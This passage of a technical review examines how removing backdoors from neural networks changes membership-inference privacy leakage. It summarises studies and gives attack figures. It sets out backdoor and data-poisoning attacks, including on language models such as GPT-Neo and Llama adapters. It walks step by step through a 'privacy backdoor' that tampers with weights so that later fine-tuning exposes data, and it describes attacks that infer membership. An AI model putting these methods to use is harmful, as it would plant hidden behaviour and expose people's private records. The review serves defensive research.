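But better accuracy on new data doesn't always mean less leakage. On a dataset of shopping records, Khalil and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class. Test accuracy rose by one percentage point, but the membership inference advantage rose too, from 0.139 to 0.164. So stable clean accuracy after cleaning doesn't prove that leakage has stayed the same.

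The same study also weakens the argument that extra passes over the data must deepen memorisation. Stopping the CIFAR-10 training after a little over half the usual time barely changed the advantage, which was 0.220 instead of 0.221. On the shopping records, stopping after a sixth of the time reduced it from 0.139 to 0.104. Extra passes seem to matter less once a network has fitted its training data almost perfectly, as a backdoored network has usually done before its owner starts to clean it.

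Super-fine-tuning combines extra passes with high learning rates, so its result alone is not enough to tell which of them changed the leakage. Separating the two would require comparing it with a network fine-tuned for the same number of epochs at a constant low rate. If that network's leakage rose or stayed the same while the super-fine-tuned network's fell, the high rates probably caused the drop. Sha and colleagues do not discuss such a comparison.

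### What the average can hide

An attack's average accuracy can fall while some people become much more exposed. Suppose that, in the test above with 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, the attack did no better than chance on 500 of the members before cleaning, but identifies all 500 with certainty afterwards. This adds about 250 correct answers, or 2.5 percentage points. If the attack is then right on 54.6% of the other 9,500 records, its overall accuracy is still 56.9%, the figure that Sha and colleagues report as an improvement. Nothing suggests that this happened in their networks, but their figures are not enough to rule it out.

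The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for such people by judging each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many models, some with the record in question and some without it. For each model, the attacker turns the probability $p$ of the correct class into a score $\phi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Let $\mu_{in}$ be the average score of the models that trained on the record and $\mu_{out}$ that of the others. If both groups of scores follow a bell curve with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the evidence that the target model trained on the record is

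$$\log\Lambda=\frac{\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}}{\sigma^2}\left(\phi-\frac{\mu_{in}+\mu_{out}}{2}\right).$$

For an ordinary photograph of a truck, the two averages nearly coincide because a model classifies it correctly whether or not it was trained on that picture. The first factor is then close to zero, and the attacker learns little. For an unusual picture that a model gets right only if it has memorised it, the averages differ widely and the evidence can be overwhelming. The attacker can therefore identify a few training pictures with near certainty and make no claim about the rest.

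Two results show that average accuracy is only loosely related to this danger. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a software library for testing how defences affect other risks, cites the original results on CIFAR-10. The attack had an average accuracy of 63.8% and identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a group of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it would correctly identify 840 members and mistake ten non-members for members. When Waheed and colleagues ran the attack on a deliberately overfitted network trained on photographs of celebrities, its average accuracy was similar, at 60.7%, but it identified only 2.7% of members, even at a false positive rate of 1%.

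The 61.8% accuracy for the BadNets network lies between these two averages, so its most exposed records could have been at serious risk or at almost none. Sha and colleagues used only one type of attack and did not report true positive rates at low false positive rates, so they did not measure whether cleaning protected the people whose records were most exposed.

### When single records become exposed

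Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, tracked the exposure of individual records during training. They saved their networks every ten epochs, usually for 400 epochs, and used the likelihood-ratio attack to estimate a true and a false positive rate for each record. Each estimate used 20 models, about half of them trained on the record in question, so each rate can change only in steps of about ten percentage points.

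Membership inference risk became uneven across records as training went on. On MNIST, attacks on most records stayed close to random guessing. On CIFAR-10, this was true of many records, but others became highly exposed, mostly those that were hard to learn. Over 70% of the records that were vulnerable at the end were already vulnerable by epoch 150.

This matters for cleaning because the supplier of a backdoored network has finished training it before the owner starts. Many of its hard records are probably already exposed, so the owner has to undo existing memorisation as well as avoid adding more. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune finished networks, so their results don't show whether a burst of high learning rates would undo existing memorisation.

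Chen and colleagues found that the training method affects how many records become more exposed. With ordinary gradient descent on CIFAR-10, up to 2.7% of the records in the safest group moved into the most exposed group in a single interval. With sharpness-aware minimisation, the principle behind FT-SAM, the peak was 0.9%. FT-SAM might therefore reduce leakage too, but it uses sharpness-aware minimisation only briefly at the end of training, whereas Chen and colleagues used it throughout.

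### Whether the backdoor itself changes leakage

In tests by Sha and colleagues, the type of backdoor affected membership leakage more than the cleaning did. Before any defence, the membership attack was right 76.5% of the time on the CIFAR-10 network with the Blended backdoor and 61.8% on the one with BadNets. This 14.7-point gap is three times the drop in the attack's accuracy after super-fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues left explaining the gap to future work.

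The gap could mean that Blended raises leakage, that BadNets lowers it, or that the two networks overfitted to different degrees for some other reason. Telling these explanations apart requires a network trained the same way without a backdoor, but the paper compares only backdoored and defended networks.

Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023) included such a network in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, which tested whether an attacker could expose other people's records by planting a backdoor. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, added 250 poisoned samples, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack. For comparison, they tested Truth Serum, which poisons the data to expose chosen records and does not use a trigger.

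| Poisoning | Accuracy on ordinary images | ASR | Accuracy of membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | | 58.3% |
| BadNets | 90.9% | 94.7% | 56.7% |
| TaCT | 90.8% | 80.5% | 51.9% |
| LIRA | 43.5% | 16.5% | 50.1% |
| Truth Serum | 85.9% | | 86.1% |

Neither of the two working backdoors, BadNets and TaCT, helped the membership attack, and TaCT made it little better than guessing. The LIRA result is uninformative because LIRA failed as a backdoor and also ruined the network. Goto and colleagues explain the difference between these backdoors and Truth Serum by looking at which neurons the images activate. Truth Serum turns the targeted record into an outlier, which the network has to memorise separately, whereas triggered images form their own group and leave the targeted record among the ordinary ones.

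If BadNets has little effect on leakage, Sha and colleagues' BadNets network was probably close to normal, and their Blended and LF networks leaked unusually much. But Goto and colleagues tested neither Blended nor LF, and only about 1% of their training samples carried the trigger, compared with 10% in the 2022 experiment. Their result shows that a backdoor does not always expose the training data, but leaves open whether it does when the dataset is heavily poisoned and the trigger is spread over the whole picture.

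### Unlearning as a defence against membership inference

More recent evidence on how later training changes leakage comes from machine unlearning. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's owner could use unlearning to protect people whose records are easy to detect. They applied unlearning to 20% of each network's training records, kept the other 80%, and ran a membership attack after each of 30 epochs. The data included CIFAR-10, photographs of faces, shopping records and hospital records. They deliberately overfitted most of the networks beforehand, so the attacks were much stronger at the start than they would be on a well-trained model.

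Negative Gradient, the simplest of the three methods Tsiolakis and colleagues tested, raises the network's error on the records it should forget. Whether it protected those records depended largely on the learning rate. In a simple CIFAR-10 network, a suitable rate lowered the attack's accuracy on them from 82.8% to 77%, but at a rate of 0.00001 the accuracy was 83.0%, so the method gave no protection. Tsiolakis and colleagues chose their rates by searching for those that protected best, so their main results show what a well-tuned method can do. An owner who cannot run a good membership attack would find it hard to tune the rate this way.

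The retained records are the closest parallel to a cleaning set, because the network continues to train on them. SFTC, another of the three methods, fine-tunes heavily on these records while confusing the network about the others. Tsiolakis and colleagues found that this strengthens the membership signal of the retained records. In the largest CIFAR-10 network, the attack's accuracy on them rose from 42% to almost 90%. This seems to support the expectation that fine-tuning deepens memorisation.

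Most of this rise looks like a recovery, though. The 42% comes from the start of the SFTC run, but the run with SCRUB, the third method, started at about 88% accuracy on what should be the same network. SFTC apparently disrupted the network first, and the fine-tuning then restored the signal. The table compares the start of each SCRUB run, as an estimate of the original exposure, with the start and end of the SFTC run. All values are approximate.

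| Dataset and network | Original exposure of retained records | Start of SFTC | End of SFTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest | 88% | 42% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 75% | 57% | 80% |
| Faces, largest | 86% | 87% | 94% |
| Shopping records, medium | 64% | 50% | 70% |
| Shopping records, largest | 80% | 51% | 65% |

Compared with the original exposure, fine-tuning raised the attack's accuracy on retained records by two to eight points in four of these cases and lowered it by 15 points in the fifth. Fine-tuning can therefore make people in the fine-tuning data easier to detect, but these increases are much smaller than the rise from 42% to 90%.

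Super-fine-tuning also disrupts the network with high learning rates and then trains it on clean data. Leakage may follow the same pattern, falling during the disruption and returning with further training, in which case the result would depend on when the owner stops. Sha and colleagues tracked the ASR and clean accuracy at each epoch, but they report membership inference only once before the cleaning and once after it.

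On a balanced test, a membership inference attack on the forgotten records reveals least when its accuracy is 50%. SFTC lowered several attack accuracies to about 40%, which Tsiolakis and colleagues treat as successful forgetting, but an attacker who notices the pattern can reverse every answer and be right 60% of the time. Tsiolakis and colleagues also note that 30 epochs of unlearning usually ruin a model's predictions, so part of the lower leakage may come from networks that no longer work well.

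A related 2024 comparison by Doughan and Itani, cited by Tsiolakis and colleagues, supports the idea that disrupting the weights can protect privacy. They compared two unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, fine-tuning and adding noise to the weights before repairing the network. The noise method greatly reduced the success of membership attacks and preserved accuracy.

### Other defences against poisoning

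Fine-tuning is only one defence against poisoned data, and others may affect privacy differently. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) survey research on the side effects of defences. The defence against poisoning in their survey is outlier removal, in which the owner deletes suspicious records and retrains the network. They judge that this arguably makes membership inference worse. When the records the network had memorised most are deleted, the retrained network memorises others, which exposes people who were previously safe.

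This does not carry over directly to fine-tuning on clean data, which deletes no records. Outlier removal is closer to ABL, which also targets suspicious samples. The higher leakage of the Blended network after ABL fits this account, but the lower leakage of the LF network does not.

Duddu and colleagues also report that adversarial training makes membership inference easier. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify deliberately altered images correctly. The network tends to memorise the altered versions of its training images, so it behaves more distinctively on members. Several methods for removing backdoors, including I-BAU and SAU, train the network in much the same way, so they might increase leakage about the images in the cleaning set even though super-fine-tuning reduced it. This is a prediction, because the survey covers adversarial training only as a defence against altered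 inputs, not as a way to remove backdoors.

The AMULET library includes both backdoor attacks and membership inference, so it could be used to test such predictions. Waheed and colleagues have so far used it instead to test whether a privacy defence, differentially private training, also stops backdoors. This defence limits how much any single record can change the model by capping each record's influence on a weight update and adding noise. Smaller values of the parameter $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B to classify film reviews, some of which contained a trigger word.

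| Poisoned reviews, out of about 67,000 | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, $\varepsilon=8$ | ASR, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost completely blocked a backdoor planted with 67 reviews but barely affected one planted with 3,367. It lowered clean accuracy by up to 2.0 points at $\varepsilon=8$ and up to 7.6 points at $\varepsilon=1$. Waheed and colleagues relate the pattern to differential privacy theory, in which protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

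However, the formal guarantee is too weak to explain the success against 67 reviews. Leaving aside a small additional term, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $k$ records by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $k=67$, this limit is about $10^{29}$, which is too high to rule out a successful attack. The protection must come from how capping and noise work in practice, so an attacker who designs the poisoned reviews with this defence in mind might do better.

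Differentially private training is also of limited use to someone who has downloaded a backdoored model. It protects only the records used during that training, and the supplier has already trained the model on the original data without it.

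## Whose data is exposed, and to whom

Cleaning can make one person's record harder to detect and another's easier, because the original training set and the cleaning set often contain different people. A clinic that cleans a downloaded network would probably use its own patients' scans, which the supplier has never seen. Sha and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart, because they cleaned each network with a clean copy of its original training set.

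What an attacker can learn also depends on what the attacker already has.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | Records at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the backdoored model | The backdoored weights and the original data | Cleaning set |
| Outsider who also downloaded the backdoored model | The backdoored weights | Both sets |
| Customer of the owner's service | Only the cleaned model's outputs | Both sets, on weaker evidence |

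The supplier learns nothing new by detecting an original record. If the backdoored version is still available, cleaning gives the original records no protection from outsiders, who can run the membership attack on that version instead.

### Forgetting of the original records

If the cleaning set consists of new records, training no longer uses the original ones once cleaning starts, and each later weight update can overwrite some of what the network memorised about them. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) says a training procedure has forgotten a record if, $k$ steps after last using it, a given privacy attack succeeds at a rate of at most $\alpha$. On a balanced test with $\alpha=50\%$, the attacker can do no better than guess. A fall in accuracy is not enough to show forgetting, because a network can get worse at a whole class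 and still carry detectable traces of individual images.

Researchers trained pairs of models, one with a few extra examples and one without, then continued training both on ordinary data only, repeatedly testing whether an attack could tell if the extra examples had been used. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and included one batch of extra examples ten times at epoch 50. The attack's precision, the share of its "member" labels that are right, was very high at first and took another ten epochs to fall to about 65%. They also put invented secrets into a speech recogniser's training data, 20 times each. The secrets were on average 330 times harder to guess after 10,000 steps without them, and after 50,000 steps they were almost as hard to guess as secrets that had never been in the training data.

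Repetition slows forgetting. On ImageNet, the attack detected examples the network had seen ten times with higher precision after almost 20,000 further steps than it detected examples seen once after 200 steps. The network also forgot hard examples more slowly than easy ones. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, reports a related result by Maini and colleagues that fine-tuning erases noisy examples quickly but atypical ones slowly. Fine-tuning may therefore erase the poisoned samples first, since they usually have wrong labels, and the genuine records of unusual people, who are often the most exposed, may last longest.

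Ordinary cleaning is probably too short to make a network forget much of its original training data. Zhu and colleagues' plain fine-tuning ran for 100 epochs on 2,500 images, or about 2,000 steps at a batch size of 128. The supplier may have shown the network each original record 200 times, as Sha and colleagues did in their original training.

High learning rates might speed up forgetting. In the ImageNet experiment, the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 60, and the model forgot examples seen just before the drop more slowly than those seen just after it, because the later updates were too small to overwrite them. Super-fine-tuning instead raises the learning rate, to a peak 100 times that of the original training. But Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues did not test such a schedule, and they found that the learning rate itself had little effect.

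The protection that forgetting gives a record also depends on the attacker not knowing exactly what data the model was trained on afterwards. An attacker who knows every later record and the order of the batches can replay the training with and without the target record and compare the results. On a small model for clothing images, this attack remained 97% accurate long after the model was last trained on the record. Few attackers would know that much about a cleaning run.

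These experiments also imply that the records a model was trained on last are the most exposed. In a cleaned model, those are the records in the cleaning set.

### Exposure in a small cleaning set

The smaller the cleaning set, the more each record influences the result. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) work this out for a simple classifier in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*. The classifier stores the average of the $S$ training examples in each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average it matches best.

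Including a record $x$ in the training set raises its own score by an amount proportional to $1/S$. The score also varies with the choice of the other examples, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$. How easily an attacker can detect the record depends on the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}}{\sigma}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}\cdot\frac{\langle x,\,x-m\rangle}{\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma x}},$$

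where $m$ is the true average of the class and $\Sigma$ describes the spread within it. For large $S$, the attacker's advantage at a fixed false positive rate therefore halves when the number of examples per class quadruples.

Real networks behaved similarly. Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained image networks on six datasets and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker's advantage fell as $S^{-0.627}$, slightly faster than in the simple model. At that rate, a set one twentieth the size would make the advantage about 6.5 times as large. The table matches some of their results to typical cleaning sets. The adapters are small trainable layers inside a frozen network.

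| Comparable cleaning set | Parts trained | Examples per class | Members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of CIFAR-10 | Last layer of a vision transformer | 256 | 5.4% |
| 5% of CIFAR-10 | Last layer of a ResNet-50 | 256 | 8.6% |
| 1% of CIFAR-10 | Last layer and adapters of a ResNet-50 | 50 | 16.5% |
| 5% of CIFAR-100 | Last layer and adapters of a ResNet-50 | 25 | 44.9% |

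A rate of 5.4% would expose 135 people in a cleaning set of 2,500. Exposure is much worse on CIFAR-100 because it spreads the same number of images over ten times as many classes.

All these networks started from clean weights and learned a new task, so the figures are only a rough guide to cleaning. A backdoored network already classifies most of the cleaning set correctly, which leaves it less to memorise. But cleaning usually changes all the weights and often passes over the same few images 100 times. Super-fine-tuning might add to the exposure, since the network relies on these images to recover its accuracy.

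The figures also don't show that the cleaning set is more exposed than the original records were before cleaning. On CIFAR-10, the original likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of members in networks trained from scratch with 2,500 images per class. For that number of images, the relation fitted by Tobaben and colleagues predicts only about 1%. Training every weight from scratch may expose records more than fine-tuning does, but the original attack also used a refinement that the attack by Tobaben and colleagues lacked.

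A larger dataset protects the most exposed people much less than it protects the average person. On a two-class medical image dataset with 65,536 examples per class, the attack identified 10.5% of members at a false positive rate of 10%, barely better than guessing, but it identified the most exposed record 49% of the time.

### An attacker who has both versions

The supplier can compare the cleaned model with the version from before cleaning, which shows what the cleaning set changed. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, illustrate this with a simple average. Suppose an owner publishes the average $\mu_0$ of $n-t$ records, adds $t$ more and publishes the new average $\mu_1$. Anyone can then compute the average of the new records alone:

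$$\frac{n\mu_1-(n-t)\mu_0}{t}.$$

If 1,000 patients have an average age of 50 and one more patient raises it to 50.03, the new patient is about 80. The second average alone would reveal almost nothing about that person.

With neural networks, the attacker compares the loss on a record before the update, $\ell_0$, with the loss after it, $\ell_1$. The attack uses either the difference $\ell_1-\ell_0$ or the ratio $\ell_1/\ell_0$, with a small constant added to both losses to keep the ratio stable. If the loss on a photograph falls much more than the loss on similar photographs, it was probably in the update. The supplier already has the old model and needs only the new model's confidence scores.

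On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, access to the old model raised the attack's accuracy from 52% to 79% when the update contained ten records. With 320 records, the attack with access to the old model was still 70% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the researchers updated a network trained on 25,000 photographs with 250 new ones. The loss ratio attack was right 68% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple attack on the updated network alone.

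For small updates, training on the new records alone usually exposed them more than training on old and new records together. An owner who is cleaning a network often has to use only new records, because the old data may contain the trigger. A mismatch between old and new data also increased the exposure. In a test with 50 new records, the accuracy of the ratio attack rose from 56% to 69% as more of those records came from unfamiliar classes, such as cars instead of airplanes. A clinic whose patients differ from those in the supplier's data might have the same problem.

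However, these updates used low learning rates. Super-fine-tuning changes the loss on almost every record, so the old model may be a worse baseline for a model cleaned this way.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, studied the reverse case, in which an owner deletes a record and retrains. Their attacker queries the original and retrained models and feeds both sets of outputs to a classifier trained on shadow models. The attack's area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. For a decision tree that generalised well, the AUC was close to 0.5 with the original model alone and 0.89 with both models. An owner who cleans a model by deleting suspicious records and retraining could expose people in the same way if their genuine records are deleted by mistake.

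Access to two versions can also help an attacker find original records that remain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, prove that access to another model trained on the same data never weakens the best possible attack. They tested models that one owner trains for different tasks, such as estimating age and recognising gender from the same faces. On one face dataset, combining the models' outputs raised attack accuracy to 86.9%, 18.4 points above the best single model. In another test, the AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six.

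The gain depends on how much the models' leaks overlap. For two equally leaky models, the formula that Huang, Li and colleagues derive for the amplification reduces to

$$\alpha=\frac{2}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the leaks. Unrelated leaks double the signal, but a correlation of 0.9 adds only 5%. The versions before and after cleaning probably remember much the same things about the original records, so the second version should add little there. For the cleaning set the formula does not apply, because the old version never saw those records and serves only as a baseline.

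### Privacy backdoors

A malicious supplier can also prepare the weights in advance so that later fine-tuning leaks more. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, call such tampering a privacy backdoor. It needs no trigger and does not change the model's predictions in the attacker's favour. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker collects target records that the victim might later use for fine-tuning.
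2. The attacker trains a clean public model to do badly on those records and normally on everything else, then publishes it.
3. The victim downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers it as a service.
4. The attacker queries the service and runs a membership attack on the target records.

In step 2, the attacker chooses weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\alpha\,L_{aux}(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,L_{target}(\theta),$$

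where $L_{aux}$ is the average loss on ordinary data, $L_{target}$ the average loss on the target records, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The minus sign drives the loss on the targets up. Fine-tuning then brings it down sharply for the targets in the victim's data and leaves it high for the others, which makes the two groups easy to tell apart.

This version did not work well on large language models, so Wen and colleagues replaced the minus sign with a plus. The model then memorises all the targets before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reinforces the targets that are in the victim's data, while the model forgets the others.

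The table shows the share of members that the attack identified at a false positive rate of 1%. The text models learned from ordinary text with invented personal details mixed in.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Normal weights | Tampered weights |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo-125M, encyclopedia text with personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
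| ClinicalBERT, medical notes with invented patients | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The victim would have little reason to suspect tampering, because after fine-tuning the tampered CLIP models trailed normal ones by less than one percentage point in accuracy. The attacker does not need to guess the right records in advance, since the attack on GPT-Neo also identified 66.4% of members among similar records it had not targeted. But the language results may overstate the danger to an ordinary record, because the researchers repeated each personal detail ten times in GPT-Neo's fine-tuning data.

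This attack relies on the same fine-tuning that owners use to clean a model. A supplier could plant both an ordinary backdoor and a privacy backdoor. An owner who discovered the first and removed it by fine-tuning on private data would reveal that data through the second. This is an inference, because Wen and colleagues did not test models being cleaned of an ordinary backdoor. The attack on GPT-Neo remained strong after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, far more than a typical cleaning run, but the high learning rates of super-fine-tuning might destroy the difference in loss that the supplier prepared.

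Wen and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Feng and Tramèr, whose tampered weights let an attacker reconstruct fine-tuning records. That attack requires reading the fine-tuned weights, so it would threaten an owner who cleans a model and republishes it.

### Side channels in data filtering

An owner who has the original training data can filter out the poisoned samples and retrain, without needing a cleaning set. But the filter's decisions can reveal who was in the data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows this for activation clustering, a backdoor defence that groups training samples by their activations in a late layer and uses the size of each group to decide what to remove.

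The attacker must be able to add training samples. If the filter's threshold is $T$ samples, the attacker adds $T-1$ copies of the target record. The copies form one group, and the real record, if it is there, brings the group up to $T$. Whether the filter removes the group therefore depends on one person's record, and the attacker can find out by checking whether the finished model has memorised the copies. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the filter removes groups below the threshold or those that reach it, but the attack works either way.)

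Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 50 CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a random half of the data, and 50 target images. The threshold was 11, so they added ten copies of each target. Groups of ten or fewer never contained the target, so the attacker was always right when concluding that it was absent. Groups of 11 or more contained the target only 70.0% of the time, because other similar images were sometimes grouped with the copies. Guessing "present" every time would have been right about 50% of the time, since each target was in about half of the training sets.

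The result depends heavily on the settings. The researchers divided the data into 600 groups to imitate a defence that targets much smaller attacks than existing versions do. They also seem to have read the group sizes directly, but a real attacker would have to infer the filter's decision from the model's outputs.

Filters that remove near-duplicates leak more. When the owner deletes every copy of a duplicated image, an attacker can add one mislabelled copy of the target and check whether that copy survived. This attack identified 98% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack. Debenedetti and colleagues note that one published poisoning defence sometimes flags near-duplicates and so is open to the same attack.

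A similar attack works in federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. A defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates look too much alike. An attacker who joins with data similar to a target organisation's can therefore infer from any reduction in their own influence whether the target is taking part. The inference was correct 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% without this information.

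### Protecting the cleaning set

The simplest protection is to clean with data that is already public, so that detecting a record reveals nothing private. Synthetic data could also work if the generator hasn't memorised real people's data. However, Zhu et al. and Wei et al. cleaned their networks with images from the original dataset, so their results don't show how well images from another source would remove a backdoor or preserve accuracy.

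An owner who must use private records can lower the risk to each person by using more of them, but the attacker can then be expected to identify more people in total. Under the relation fitted by Tobaben and colleagues, doubling the cleaning set reduces the attacker's advantage over each person by about a third. Because the set then contains twice as many people, the number the attacker is expected to identify rises by about 30%.

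Differentially private fine-tuning gives a formal limit. With privacy parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, any membership attack must satisfy

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

If the fine-tuning is differentially private with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, no attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify more than about 0.27% of the members of the fine-tuning set. At $\varepsilon=8$, the guarantee no longer rules out an attack that identifies nearly all of them. The guarantee holds for any starting weights, even ones the attacker chose, so it covers both privacy backdoors and attacks that compare the model before and after fine-tuning. It does not protect the records used to train the original model.

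Jagielski, Wu and colleagues tested attacks on privately updated models using Fashion-MNIST. Their best attack reached a precision of only 59% at $\varepsilon=0.26$ and 63% at $\varepsilon=1.1$. Below $\varepsilon=1$, also having the old version of the model helped the attacker little.

Private training can lower clean accuracy by several points, as Waheed and colleagues found with film reviews. Tobaben and colleagues say the drop is often negligible with a good pre-trained model and tens of thousands of examples per class, but few cleaning sets are that large. Private training might also be worse at removing backdoors. It caps how far each record can move the weights, and Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors when the weights do not move far enough.

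Training only a LoRA adapter also helps protect the cleaning set but may fail to remove the backdoor. It reduced the success of Wen and colleagues' attack on GPT-Neo from 87.4% to 32.6%, and to 4.9% when combined with 4-bit weights. The model's loss on ordinary text rose from 3.19 to 3.38 with the adapter alone and to 3.43 with both. Luong and Chen found that training an adapter on clean data tends to leave a backdoor in the frozen model intact.

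An owner who runs the model as a private service can also withhold confidence scores, but showing fewer of them is not enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' attack still worked when the service revealed only the highest score. Wen and colleagues' attack still identified 44.8% of members from the top five scores. Returning only the predicted label stopped the attack on deleted records, as did temperature scaling, which makes the scores less extreme without changing the predicted label. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, an attacker who sees only whether each prediction is right gains nothing from having the old version.

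Returning only labels makes attacks on deleted records harder but does not prevent them. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a newer attack that needs only labels. The attacker repeatedly queries both versions of the model with added noise and observes how the outputs change. Returning only labels also deprives customers of confidence scores they need.
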